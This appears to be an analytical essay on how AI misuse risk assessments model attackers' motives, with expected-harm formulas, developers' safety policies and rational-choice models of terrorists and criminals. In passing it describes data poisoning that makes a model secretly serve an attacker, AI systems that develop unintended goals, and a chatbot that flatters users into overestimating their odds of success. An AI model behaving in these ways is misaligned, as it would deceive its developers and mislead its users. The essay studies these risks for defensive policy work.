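# Modelling ideologically motivated attackers in AI misuse risk assessments

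## What a misuse threat model is and where motive enters it

A misuse threat model is a written account of who might use an AI system to cause serious harm, how they would do it, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage would follow. AI developers write threat models to help them decide whether to release an AI model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The person or group who might cause the harm is called the threat actor, or attacker. Most threat models concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attacks on computer systems.

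Threat modelling is an old term in computer security. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes it from the broader "risk modelling" because it implies that somebody poses the threat. Many AI risks involve no such person, since a system can fail without anybody wanting it to, but misuse always involves a person who has reasons for acting.

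*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the procedure fairly completely. Before training a model, the developer lists threat profiles. Each profile names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would result. The developer then estimates how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, tests the model on the relevant tasks, has a team try to get around the safeguards, and uses the results to make the deployment decision.

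Many large developers have also published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model crosses a lower threshold, the developer might offer it only to verified users. If it crosses a high one, the developer might not release it to the public at all, as Anthropic decided with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. The decision matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, so it cannot undo the release if it guessed wrong about the attacker.

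### Expected harm as a product of three terms

To turn a threat model into an estimate, analysts usually break the risk into parts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use the standard form for catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how many attacks of a given kind people try in a year. The success rate is the share of those attempts that achieve the intended harm, and severity is the harm that a successful attack does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same product of these three quantities. For misuse, it splits the attempt rate into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could affect the two separately, by tempting more people to attack or by letting each attacker try more often.

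Take some invented numbers. Ten groups each try an attack twice a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success injures five people. The expected harm is 20 × 0.10 × 5, or ten people injured a year. Now suppose that a new AI model raises the success rate from 10% to 15% and changes nothing else. The expected harm rises to fifteen. (These are long-run averages. Ten injuries every year and a thousand injuries once a century give the same figure, although few people would regard them as the same risk.)

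The same calculation can include the release decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for expected harm that multiplies attack volume, success probability and harm for each route an attacker might take, then weights each route by its exposure under a given form of release. A developer could in principle compare an open-weight release with a restricted one using this formula.

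### Attackers and their reasons

An ideological actor is an attacker whose main aim is to advance a political, religious or other cause rather than to make money. A profit-seeking actor attacks only when they expect the attack to earn them more than it costs.

A profit-seeking attacker is easier to model than an ideological one. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Their attacker is a capable cybercrime group that "aims to maximize their profit over time". They acknowledge that they chose this attacker from among several types. They note that early attacks on the internet often came from curiosity or ideology, as when hackers in 1996 changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Other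 attackers aim to steal trade secrets or serve a state.

The two types do not cover every attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also lists thrill seekers, who break into systems for entertainment, and insiders, who may be disgruntled employees or recruits of a foreign state or ideological group. Mixed motives are presumably common too, which is why an ideological actor is defined by its main aim.

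Attackers also differ in number. A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction from an organisation. A cell is a handful of people working together. An organisation has leaders, divided roles and some ability to outlast its members. The boundaries vary between sources. Zhang's lowest tier includes both individuals and groups of two to four people, so it is broader than the definition of a lone actor used here. The highest tier starts at a hundred members.

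Size and motive vary independently, and neither determines what an attacker can do. Zhang estimates that the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms cost no more than about $75, while the sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group behind a 1995 sarin attack, cost about $69 million in today's money, though both attackers served a cause.

Motive is why someone wants to attack, intent is what they mean to do, and capability is what they are able to do. Two people who hate the same government share a motive, but one may intend to deface its website and the other to kill its officials, and only the first may be capable of carrying out the plan. People with different motives can also share an intent. A criminal and a militant may both intend to shut down a hospital's computers, but the criminal will restore them for a ransom, while the militant may refuse any payment.

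Writers on AI risk sometimes draw these lines in different places. Chin uses intent only to distinguish misuse from accident, so all CBRN misuse is classed as "intentional", whether the attacker means to frighten a few people or to kill thousands. Zhang profiles attackers by six attributes, all of them capacities: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang's two worked examples nevertheless include motive. One is a radicalised microbiologist, working alone and with little money, who has pursued a plan for several months. The other is a criminal group of five that works on a scale of days because its members want a quick payoff. Zhang counts the time horizon as a capacity, but in both examples it depends largely on what the attackers want.

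### How motive acts on each term

Motive most obviously affects the attempt rate, since people need a reason to attack. Kempkey and colleagues treat the desire to commit a catastrophic attack as a separate barrier, alongside knowledge, materials and organisation. Terrorist groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and indiscriminate killing would put all three at risk.

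Kempkey and colleagues reach different conclusions in two cases about whether better tools raise the attempt rate when motive is unchanged. When fighters bring skills home from a war zone, they judge a rise in attempts unlikely, because the skills improve "execution, not underlying motivation". When AI helps with planning, they call a rise a realistic possibility now and likely as systems improve. They stress that these judgements are about direction, not size. The two conclusions can be consistent, because the fighters were already fighting, whereas the people who turn to an AI model may include some who had the wish to attack but lacked the means. On this reading, a more capable model adds attempts only to the extent that such people exist, and testing the model cannot reveal how many there are.

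Motive also affects how long attackers keep going, and so how many attempts each one makes. Commitment to a cause does not always make people patient. Zhang cites a dataset of American terrorism cases, 272 of which had usable information on timing. Planning took less than a day in about one in twenty of these cases and no more than ten days in one in five, and nearly all the cases were over within three years.

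The success rate depends on motive through the choice of method and target. The criminals in Carlini and colleagues' model have no interest in particular victims. They want attacks that are cheap to run against as many profitable targets as possible, and if a tenth of the attempts fail because the AI made a mistake, they lose about a tenth of the value. This means that tolerance of failure is not what distinguishes the ideological actor. A criminal with a million cheap attempts can put up with a great deal of it. The harder case is someone who accepts poor odds on a single attempt that costs years of work, or their liberty, or their life, against a target that they would not exchange for an easier one. (The formal version of this choice needs a decision rule, which comes later.)

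Ideology can raise or lower the severity of an attack. A profit-seeking actor does harm as a means to another end and often has a reason to limit it, since a ruined victim cannot pay. For an ideological actor, harm may be the purpose, or the cause may forbid it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* separates cyberterrorists, who want disruption or destruction, from hacktivists, who act on a political or social ideology and typically deface websites or leak incriminating documents. Hacktivists' attacks are less often destructive than those of criminals. An assessor who assumes that ideological attackers all want mass casualties will misjudge many of them.

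A variant of the invented example replaces the ten groups with ten others who persist for longer, choose a harder method and want to hurt more people. The AI model raises the success rate by half in both rows.

| | Attempts a year | Success rate without the model | People injured per success | Expected harm without the model | Expected harm with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten groups | 20 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
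| Second ten groups | 40 | 5% | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The expected harm from the second set of groups is six times that from the first, but an assessor who looked only at success rates would conclude that the second set was half as dangerous.

The example also shows a weakness in the method, since multiplying separate estimates is safe only if the analyst has accounted for how the terms depend on each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence, which it calls "rarely justified". The number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs in a model with five parameters to forty-five in a model with ten. The paper's example is AI capabilities, which tend to improve together across the steps of an attack. Motive seems to be another case, because it affects the attempt rate, the method and the severity at once.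 An analyst who takes the attempt rate from ordinary crime and the severity from terrorism may be modelling an attacker who does not exist.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Developers usually assess what their model adds to existing dangers, and they use two terms for this. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability from using an AI model, compared with the tools available without it. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a given model adds to what already exists. In the first row of the table, the uplift is the rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%, and the marginal risk is five more people injured a year.

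Researchers measure uplift by experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with an AI model and with some baseline, such as internet access without AI. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. This is a large effect on ability, but the participants were not trying to hurt anyone, and the result can't be used to estimate how many people would try.

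Some researchers use "uplift" more widely. Murray and colleagues apply it to a rise in any term of the risk equation, and so does *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses their method on nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine, the AI models of the time raised the estimated total risk. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. The paper advises against relying on the exact figures, but the pattern is a reason to consider more than success rates when assessing AI's effect.

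Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations have no shared baseline and variously compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing a new model only with those already released, because total risk can then grow without limit while each increase looks small. If five successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the previous level, total risk rises by 61%, though each comparison shows only 10%.

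The table shows that marginal risk also depends on the attacker. The same proportional uplift adds five injuries a year in the first row and thirty in the second. An assessment could therefore go wrong if it rests on the assumption, stated or not, that the attacker weighs gain against risk as a criminal business does. Carlini and colleagues state this assumption and limit their conclusions to match. The assumption is more worrying in assessments that leave it unstated.

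A developer who wants to know only the factor by which the model raises expected harm could ignore motive, because that factor is 1.5 in both rows. But some thresholds are absolute. California's law on frontier models, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and a developer cannot tell from a ratio whether an attacker would aim for that. The factor is also the same in both rows only because the example holds attempts and severity fixed when the model becomes available. If the model also enables attempts by people who already wanted to attack but could not, or leads existing attackers to try something more ambitious, the factor will depend on who they are and what they want.

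## Checking what current AI risk assessments assume about the attacker

Few published risk assessments state what the attacker wants. Readers usually have to infer it from the words the developer uses for the attacker, how many attempts the developer's tests allow, and how large a harm must be to count. These choices fit some motives better than others, even when the developer had no particular motive in mind.

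### The words developers use for attackers

Zhang read the frontier safety policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026 and copied out every phrase that described an attacker in connection with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) had no such phrases. The other eight had about forty in total, nearly all about skill, education, money or the number of people involved.

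Amazon, for instance, refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Microsoft grades attackers as low-skilled, medium-skilled or expert, and equates expertise with a doctorate in a related field. Meta's attackers range from small cells of low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. The most detailed description comes from the AI company Magic, which imagines a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power attacking critical infrastructure. Magic does not give the student's motive, but someone who spends that much must either expect a return or strongly want to cause the damage.

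The clearest exception is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists "terrorists" among the potential attackers for biological and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks it lists "professional hackers", which suggests people who hack for a living, though they could work for a gang or a government. A few other companies hint at what an attacker is like without giving a motive. The technology company G42 writes of "a determined actor", which describes persistence. Google DeepMind mentions state actors, and Meta wants its tests to model "incentivized adversaries" but does not name the incentive.

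Zhang instead complains that a word like "terrorists" gives evaluators nothing to calibrate a test against. This seems right, since ideological attackers' budgets vary widely. But a phrase like "PhD level" has the opposite fault, because it specifies what attackers can do but not whether they would ever do it.

The developers who describe attackers most fully also tend to keep their models closed. Zhang notes that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, have published very little on the subject, although they have the least control over who uses a model after release.

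### Revisions since the survey

Developers revise these policies often, so a quotation can be out of date within months. Zhang used version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, but version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In version 3.4, the attacker for known chemical and biological weapons is still an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, the attacker is a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

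Anthropic adds that it means teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". That judgement must rest partly on a view of who wants such weapons, but the thresholds describe only the team's budget and staff. The company leaves the full specification of its threat models to its Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months, so judging its assumptions requires reading those as well.

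OpenAI has two frameworks in force. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The risk tiers in the newer framework refer to novices with a basic technical background, experts and small organisations, but not to terrorists.

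Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the older framework, after a model called Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, and concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This definition doesn't include a human attacker. If a model can do the skilled work itself, the attacker's own skill matters less, and an assessment mostly needs to describe what the attacker wants and whether they can get access.

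### Assumptions built into tests and thresholds

Most developers say they want their tests to be realistic. OpenAI, in a passage Zhang quotes, aims to approximate the high end of the effort attackers would put into getting a model to misbehave. Zhang replies that what counts as realistic depends on the attacker. For example, evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any try succeeds, and they need to know which attacker they are modelling to decide whether to allow five tries or a hundred.

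Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is about 10% for five tries and 87% for a hundred. The same model could therefore look safe or dangerous depending on *k*. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy when breaking into a computer but may be very hard in a laboratory. Zhang treats the choice of *k* as a matter of the attacker's time and money. It surely also depends on how much the attacker cares, because someone with plenty of both may still give up after five failures if there is an easier way to make money.

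Thresholds can also rest on such assumptions. Meta's description of dangerous cyber capability, as Zhang quotes it, involves work that would take expert teams a month or more and that the model makes significantly cheaper or faster. Lower costs matter to a profit-seeking attacker because they make some unprofitable attacks profitable. They matter less to an ideological attacker who was already willing to pay the old price, unless the attacker couldn't afford it.

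Google DeepMind's judgement about theft is a less obvious case. It considers the attackers who would gain most from CBRN help to have low to medium resources, and therefore to be unlikely to be able to steal a model at the level of the third of five tiers defined by the research organisation RAND, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. This inference is reasonable for outsiders, but an employee who sympathises with a cause already has access and needs little money. The judgement therefore holds only if there is no such employee or if internal controls would stop one.

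### A taxonomy of capacities

Zhang addresses vague descriptions by turning the six attributes into a form that evaluators fill in before they run a test. Each attribute has four or five tiers, 29 in all. A completed profile lists one tier for each attribute, and each attribute affects how the test should run.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
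| Technical sophistication | Uses a model through ordinary interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible | How hard testers try to draw out the capability |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Which steps testers can take as already solved |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | A hundred or more, with institutional memory | Whether participants work alone or share tasks |
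| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities in continuous use | What equipment and software participants get |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The budget of the test |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | How long participants have |

The form leaves motive out by design. Zhang followed a standard taxonomy-building method that starts by choosing one overarching characteristic. Zhang chose "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries" in causing harm with AI. A finished profile therefore describes an attacker "without referencing any particular identity or affiliation".

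This makes auditing easier, because an auditor can check whether a test budget matches a tier, while a claim about what somebody wants would be harder to check. Zhang wants outside bodies to audit the budgets this way and to record profiles in a public registry before the results are known, much as economists register their plans for an experiment.

But Zhang's example of the radicalised microbiologist shows the form's limits. If this person were replaced by an equally trained one who hopes to extort money from a government, all six tiers could stay the same. Both attackers would need the same capability test, so the form works for that purpose. But they would probably not be equally common, and they would respond differently to a safeguard that raises the chance of arrest. The extortionist might also be content with a credible threat, so "success" could mean something different for each.

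Zhang built the form so that others can add rows, and one could be added for motive. Motives can't be ordered from less to more like the other attributes, so this row would need a different format. A short description of what the attacker is trying to achieve, and what they would give up for it, might be enough.

### Schemes that record motive or type

Some existing schemes do include this sort of information. STIX 2.1 is a standard language that companies and governments use to exchange information about cyberattacks. As Zhang describes it, STIX labels an attacker by type (twelve terms, including criminal, hacker and terrorist), by role in the operation, and by sophistication on a seven-level scale. Zhang took the tiers for technical sophistication from that scale but left out the types, reasoning that STIX labels were meant for sharing intelligence, not for calibrating tests. A type is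 also only a rough guide to motive. "Terrorist" implies a cause and "criminal" usually implies money, but a "hacker" could have almost any motive.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make more use of motive. They examine tampering with AI models, for example by corrupting training data so that a model secretly serves the attacker. They profile four kinds of attacker: nation states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI systems that have developed goals their developers did not intend. For each, they record motivation, technical capability, resources, means of access and the consequences of getting caught. They judge states the most likely to attempt such an attack, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They also judge terrorists less likely than states to succeed.

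They leave out cybercriminals and other financially motivated groups because tampering with a model pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. They consider one way to profit from it, biasing the advice that financial firms get from AI and trading ahead of them, but conclude that simpler crimes offer a better return for the effort. This is a good way to exclude an attacker because the reason is explicit. If somebody finds a lucrative use for a corrupted model, readers can see that the exclusion no longer holds.

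The ranking does not transfer to other kinds of misuse. For ransomware, criminals would probably rank near the top and terrorists near the bottom. The ranking is also based on judgement, not on data about attempt rates. The "insider" category groups people by access, so it puts ideologues together with recruits of foreign intelligence services and employees with a grudge. Banerjee and Aarne think the prospect of prosecution deters insiders to some extent, which may be true of the group on average but wrong about the ideologues.

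In a footnote, they say they expect AI tools to give terrorist groups cyberattack abilities that these groups now lack. If they are right, a profile built only from what terrorists can do today will go out of date as models improve, while an account of what terrorists want may last much longer.

### Terrorism as a missing category

Terrorism researchers have a more basic complaint, that developers and governments do not assess terrorist misuse as a separate risk. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, compared the main frameworks and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk area, although all three ban terrorist use in their usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic mention extremism in the documents that accompany some recent models, as a category of forbidden content or a scenario for testers, but do not define it there.

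Heath finds the same pattern in government. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but not terrorism. The UK AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse but does not name terrorism separately. A bill before the US Congress would require an assessment of terrorist use of AI every year for six years, but would place no duties on developers. The United Nations has published a voluntary guide for people who work on preventing extremism.

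Heath runs a company that works on AI testing and so stands to benefit somewhat from more of it, but anyone can check these claims against the documents. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) likewise calls for safety work to follow more closely how extremists actually use these tools.

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), developers' reports and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as a credible concern. But they mostly leave out the kinds of attack terrorists usually carry out. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) that developers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction while guns and conventional explosives kill thousands of people every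 year. He wants developers to weigh the probability of an attack as well as its magnitude.

Assessments exclude conventional attacks in two ways, the first of which is by size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same figures as California's law, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and applies them to each incident separately. By Brobst's figures, the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the San Bernardino attack killed 14, so neither would count. Twenty attacks like the one in Boston would kill a hundred people without meeting the threshold.

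OpenAI's framework also excludes attacks by category. It covers the same four categories as the European code, and a conventional bombing or shooting belongs to none of them. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Paris attacks of 2015 killed 130, both well over the death threshold, so lowering the threshold would not bring these attacks into scope. Anthropic's policy has a similar effect because it covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and leaves lesser ones to its usage policy and other work.

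Brobst attributes the difference between the Boston and Oklahoma City attacks, and between the San Bernardino and Paris attacks, largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI could help with. He chose these cases to make the point, and organisation may also explain part of the gap, since ISIS was behind the Paris attacks. Still, the cases show how an attack could rise above the threshold without a change in the type of weapon.

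How much the omission matters in practice depends on how much AI adds to such attacks, which is disputed. Heath acknowledges that some terrorism scholars regard terrorist use of AI as experimental and the risk as overstated. But Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that US government investigators got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

A separate category for terrorism would overlap with CBRN and cyberattacks, because the existing categories are mostly kinds of harm, while terrorism is defined partly by the attacker's purpose. It might be tidier to add a category for conventional attacks and to state the attacker's motive under every category.

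### Is a threshold based on capability enough?

Developers have sound reasons to define their thresholds by capability. A model that cannot help a novice make a weapon cannot help one who is a jihadist, a neo-Nazi or an extortionist, so assessors don't have to decide which of them is most likely. Testers can measure capability before release, when there are no users to study. After release, people can lie about their reasons, and an attacker's question may look like a student's. An assessor who guesses at motives may leave out the group that eventually attacks. Where the harm could be as large as a pandemic, a developer might reasonably refuse to rely on there being few people who want to cause one.

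This defence works well as long as tests can show that a model is below the threshold, which is becoming difficult. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be impossible. That month David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

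If a developer cannot rule out that its model has a dangerous capability, it has to argue that harm is unlikely for some other reason, and that argument requires assumptions about the attacker. In their own standards, Anthropic recommends that companies make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after its safeguards. The probability of harm depends on how many people try to cause it, which no capability test measures.

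A model that crosses a capability threshold may therefore add a great deal of risk or very little. Considering motive can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, because hardly anyone may want to use even a frightening capability. To account for motive, assessors need only a rough estimate of how many people hold a motive and act on it, not knowledge of any individual's intentions. Records of past attacks offer at least a starting point for that estimate.

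A second problem is how long an attacker needs a workaround to last. Anthropic's standard for safeguards is that attackers should find them difficult to get around "reliably, sustainably". This test suits a criminal business, which needs a method that keeps working, but someone planning a single attack may need it to work only long enough to get a few answers. The standard is probably about right for a weapon that takes months of troubleshooting, but it could be too lenient for simpler attacks.

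A threshold also doesn't determine which safeguard to use once a model has crossed it. A refusal affects everyone who asks, whatever their reasons. Account bans, higher prices and the threat of prosecution work by making misuse less worthwhile, so they should work best on people who want to stay in business. Any estimate that these measures greatly reduce risk therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker's motive, whether or not the assessment states it.

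A capability threshold is a sensible trigger for closer scrutiny. Assessors can often ignore motive below the threshold, but above it both the risk estimate and the choice of safeguards depend on who the attacker is.

### Questions to put to an assessment

- What does the attacker want? If the assessment gives only skill and resources, would the conclusion change for a different motive?
- Is there an attempt rate, and does it come from the same kind of attacker as the estimate of severity?
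- How many tries and how much time did testers have, and would this attacker give up sooner or later than they did?
- Which harms does the threshold exclude by size and which by category, and does anyone add up the small ones?
- Do any of the safeguards work only if the attacker cares about cost, arrest or survival?
- Could a sympathetic insider supply what the attacker lacks?
- If the assessor has ruled out a type of attacker, what is the reason, and what would make it stop being true?
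- Is this the current version of the policy, and does the developer describe its attackers more fully in another document?

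## Modelling the attacker's decision: money against a cause

To estimate the attempt rate, an assessor needs a model of how attackers decide. The simplest, from economics, is that people attempt an attack when they expect it to leave them better off, by their own standards, than not attempting it. This fits many criminals reasonably well. Researchers disagree about how well it fits terrorists, but much of their disagreement is about what to count when working out whether an attacker would be better off.

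### The break-even probability

Suppose an attacker believes that an attempt will succeed with probability *p*. Four other quantities matter:

- *G*, what the attacker gains from success
- *L*, what the attacker loses by failing, such as years in prison
- *c*, the cost of trying, which the attacker pays either way
- *A*, the value of the attempt itself, whatever the outcome, such as publicity or martyrdom

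If all four are on the same scale, and doing nothing is worth zero, then

expected value of an attempt = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* + *A*

This is positive when *p*(*G* + *L*) is greater than *L* + *c* − *A*. Dividing by *G* + *L* gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which the attempt is still worthwhile:

break-even probability = (*L* + *c* − *A*) / (*G* + *L*)

The top of the fraction is what a certain failure would cost the attacker. The bottom is how much better success is than failure.

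*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses a shorter version, in which a crime becomes more likely when *p* times the benefits exceeds (1 − *p*) times the costs. This version has no separate term for the attempt itself, the term that matters most for some ideological actors.

To take invented numbers, a profit-seeker with *G* = 100, *L* = 50, *c* = 10 and *A* = 0 has a break-even probability of 60/150, or 40%. A results-minded ideologue, who wants success just as much but hardly minds prison, might have *L* = 5, which gives 15/105, or about 14%. For a would-be martyr, who has the same *L* but also values the attempt itself (*A* = 12), the figure falls to 3/105, or about 3%. If *A* were above 15, the break-even probability would be negative, and the attempt would be worthwhile to the attacker even if certain to fail.

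The difference in this example comes entirely from *L* and *A*, not from the cause itself. A ransomware criminal living in a country that never extradites anyone may also have *L* = 5, and would then accept the same odds as the results-minded ideologue. An ideologue with a career and young children may have an *L* of 50 or more. Knowing that an attacker is a "terrorist" or a "criminal" is therefore not enough to determine the break-even probability.

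A model also has to define success as the attacker would. Dugan and colleagues used the US aviation regulator's definition, under which hijackers succeed if they reach their destination and nobody immediately arrests or kills them. They point out that this definition would make the attacks of 11 September 2001 a failure. A hijacker who wants attention might consider it a success just to get a weapon past the airport gate.

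### When AI improves the odds

Now suppose an AI model raises the chance of success from 2% to 10% for a hard attack, and from 20% to 45% for an easier one. The table gives the expected number of successes per potential attacker, which is zero for anyone who doesn't try.

| Attacker | Break-even probability | Hard attack (2% to 10%) | Easier attack (20% to 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker | 40% | 0 to 0: never tries | 0 to 0.45: starts trying |
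| Results-minded ideologue | 14% | 0 to 0: never tries | 0.20 to 0.45: succeeds more often |
| Would-be martyr | 3% | 0 to 0.10: starts trying | 0.20 to 0.45: succeeds more often |

For the hard attack, all the added risk comes from the would-be martyr. For the easier attack, the profit-seeker adds the most, 0.45 successes compared with 0.25 for each ideologue, because the ideologues were already attacking. Everyone in a column gets the same uplift in ability, but the added risk is largest for those whom the uplift moves past their break-even point. An assessor who considered only profit-seekers would therefore dismiss the hard attack, and one who considered only ideologues would underestimate the easier one.

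Real populations don't have a single break-even point. Let *F*(*p*) be the share of *N* potential attackers whose break-even probability is below *p*. If the chance of success rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the expected number of successes rises by

*N*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)*F*(*p*₁) + *Np*₂[*F*(*p*₂) − *F*(*p*₁)]

The first term is the increase in successes from people who would have attacked anyway and now succeed more often. The second is the increase from people who would not have attacked before. If 30 out of 100 people would attack at a 20% chance of success and 40 would at 45%, raising the chance from 20% to 45% increases expected successes from 6 to 18. Existing attackers account for 7.5 of that increase and new attackers for 4.5. An assessor who multiplied the original 6 by the improvement in the success rate would predict 13.5 and miss the successes from new attackers.

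AI can also make an attempt cheaper. If *c* falls from 10 to 2, the break-even probability falls from 40% to about 35% for the profit-seeker and from 14% to about 7% for the results-minded ideologue. The would-be martyr's becomes negative. The same saving lowers the ideologues' break-even probabilities more because they have less to lose, so cost made up more of what deterred them.

Here *p* is the attacker's own estimate of the probability of success. If a chatbot persuades a results-minded ideologue that the odds are 20%, that person will make the attempt even if they are really 5%. The number of attempts therefore depends on the mistaken estimate, although the expected harm from each attempt depends on the true probability. An AI model that flatters its users could raise the attempt rate without making anyone more capable, and a capability test would not detect this.

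### Becker, Landes and the unattacked majority

The economic view of crime owes most to Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals face different benefits and costs from other people but may have the same basic motives.

For simplicity, the formula above sets the value of the alternatives to zero. If the profit-seeker could earn 20 elsewhere without risk, the break-even probability would be 80/150, or 53%.

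Becker's general model of crime defines the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so that income can include the satisfaction of taking revenge, gaining prestige or serving a cause.

Becker also allows for people's attitudes to risk, which the simple formula ignores. Judges and others with experience of the courts commonly think that a higher chance of conviction deters people more than a proportionally longer sentence. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range. If so, some people may accept terrible odds because they like risk, and an analyst can't infer from the odds alone that an attacker is motivated by a cause.

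William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* applies Becker's model to hijacking. It describes a wave of hijackers who demanded a ransom and a parachute. The wave began in late 1971, when a man using the name D. B. Cooper jumped from an airliner with $200,000 and was never found. Seventeen imitators followed, demanding over $300,000 on average, and all of them failed. Three died, and the eleven who went to prison received an average of 43 years. The attempts had stopped by the end of 1972.

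Under the formula, if preparation cost nothing, one chance in eighteen of winning $300,000 is worth taking only for someone who values the loss from failure at less than about $18,000. Few people would consider 43 years in prison so small a loss, so this was a very bad bet. But the early imitators didn't know these odds, since the one case they had heard of was a success. Earlier research that Dugan and colleagues summarise found that each successful extortion hijacking in the United States led to two more attempts on average, while failures led to none, as one would expect if people estimate *p* from the examples they see.

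Landes found the same responsiveness in the wider statistics. Between 1968 and 1972 there were 124 hijackings of US aircraft, and the authorities caught the hijackers within a year in about 45% of cases. Landes estimated that a rate of 80% would have prevented 68 to 78 of them. The obvious rival explanation is that hijacking was a fad which passed, so Landes used hijackings abroad to measure the fad and still found a strong effect of the chance of capture. Apparent insanity did not seem to make much difference either. About a quarter of captured hijackers went to mental institutions, and the proportion was no higher after 1973, when everyone was caught, than before. (There were only twelve captured hijackers in the later period, so this is weak evidence.)

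Most internet users come to no harm from computer crime in a given year, although most have weaknesses that a criminal could exploit. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that criminals who attack people in bulk have to make a profit over everyone they target, not only the people who are vulnerable. In their example, trying a dog's name as the password may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

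Suppose that each name costs $1 to discover and that one in a thousand opens an account worth $500. The criminal gets back only 50 cents per dollar spent, so gives up. Somebody who wants to get into one particular person's account for political reasons still pays the dollar. If an AI model can find the names for 10 cents each, the criminal's attack becomes profitable.

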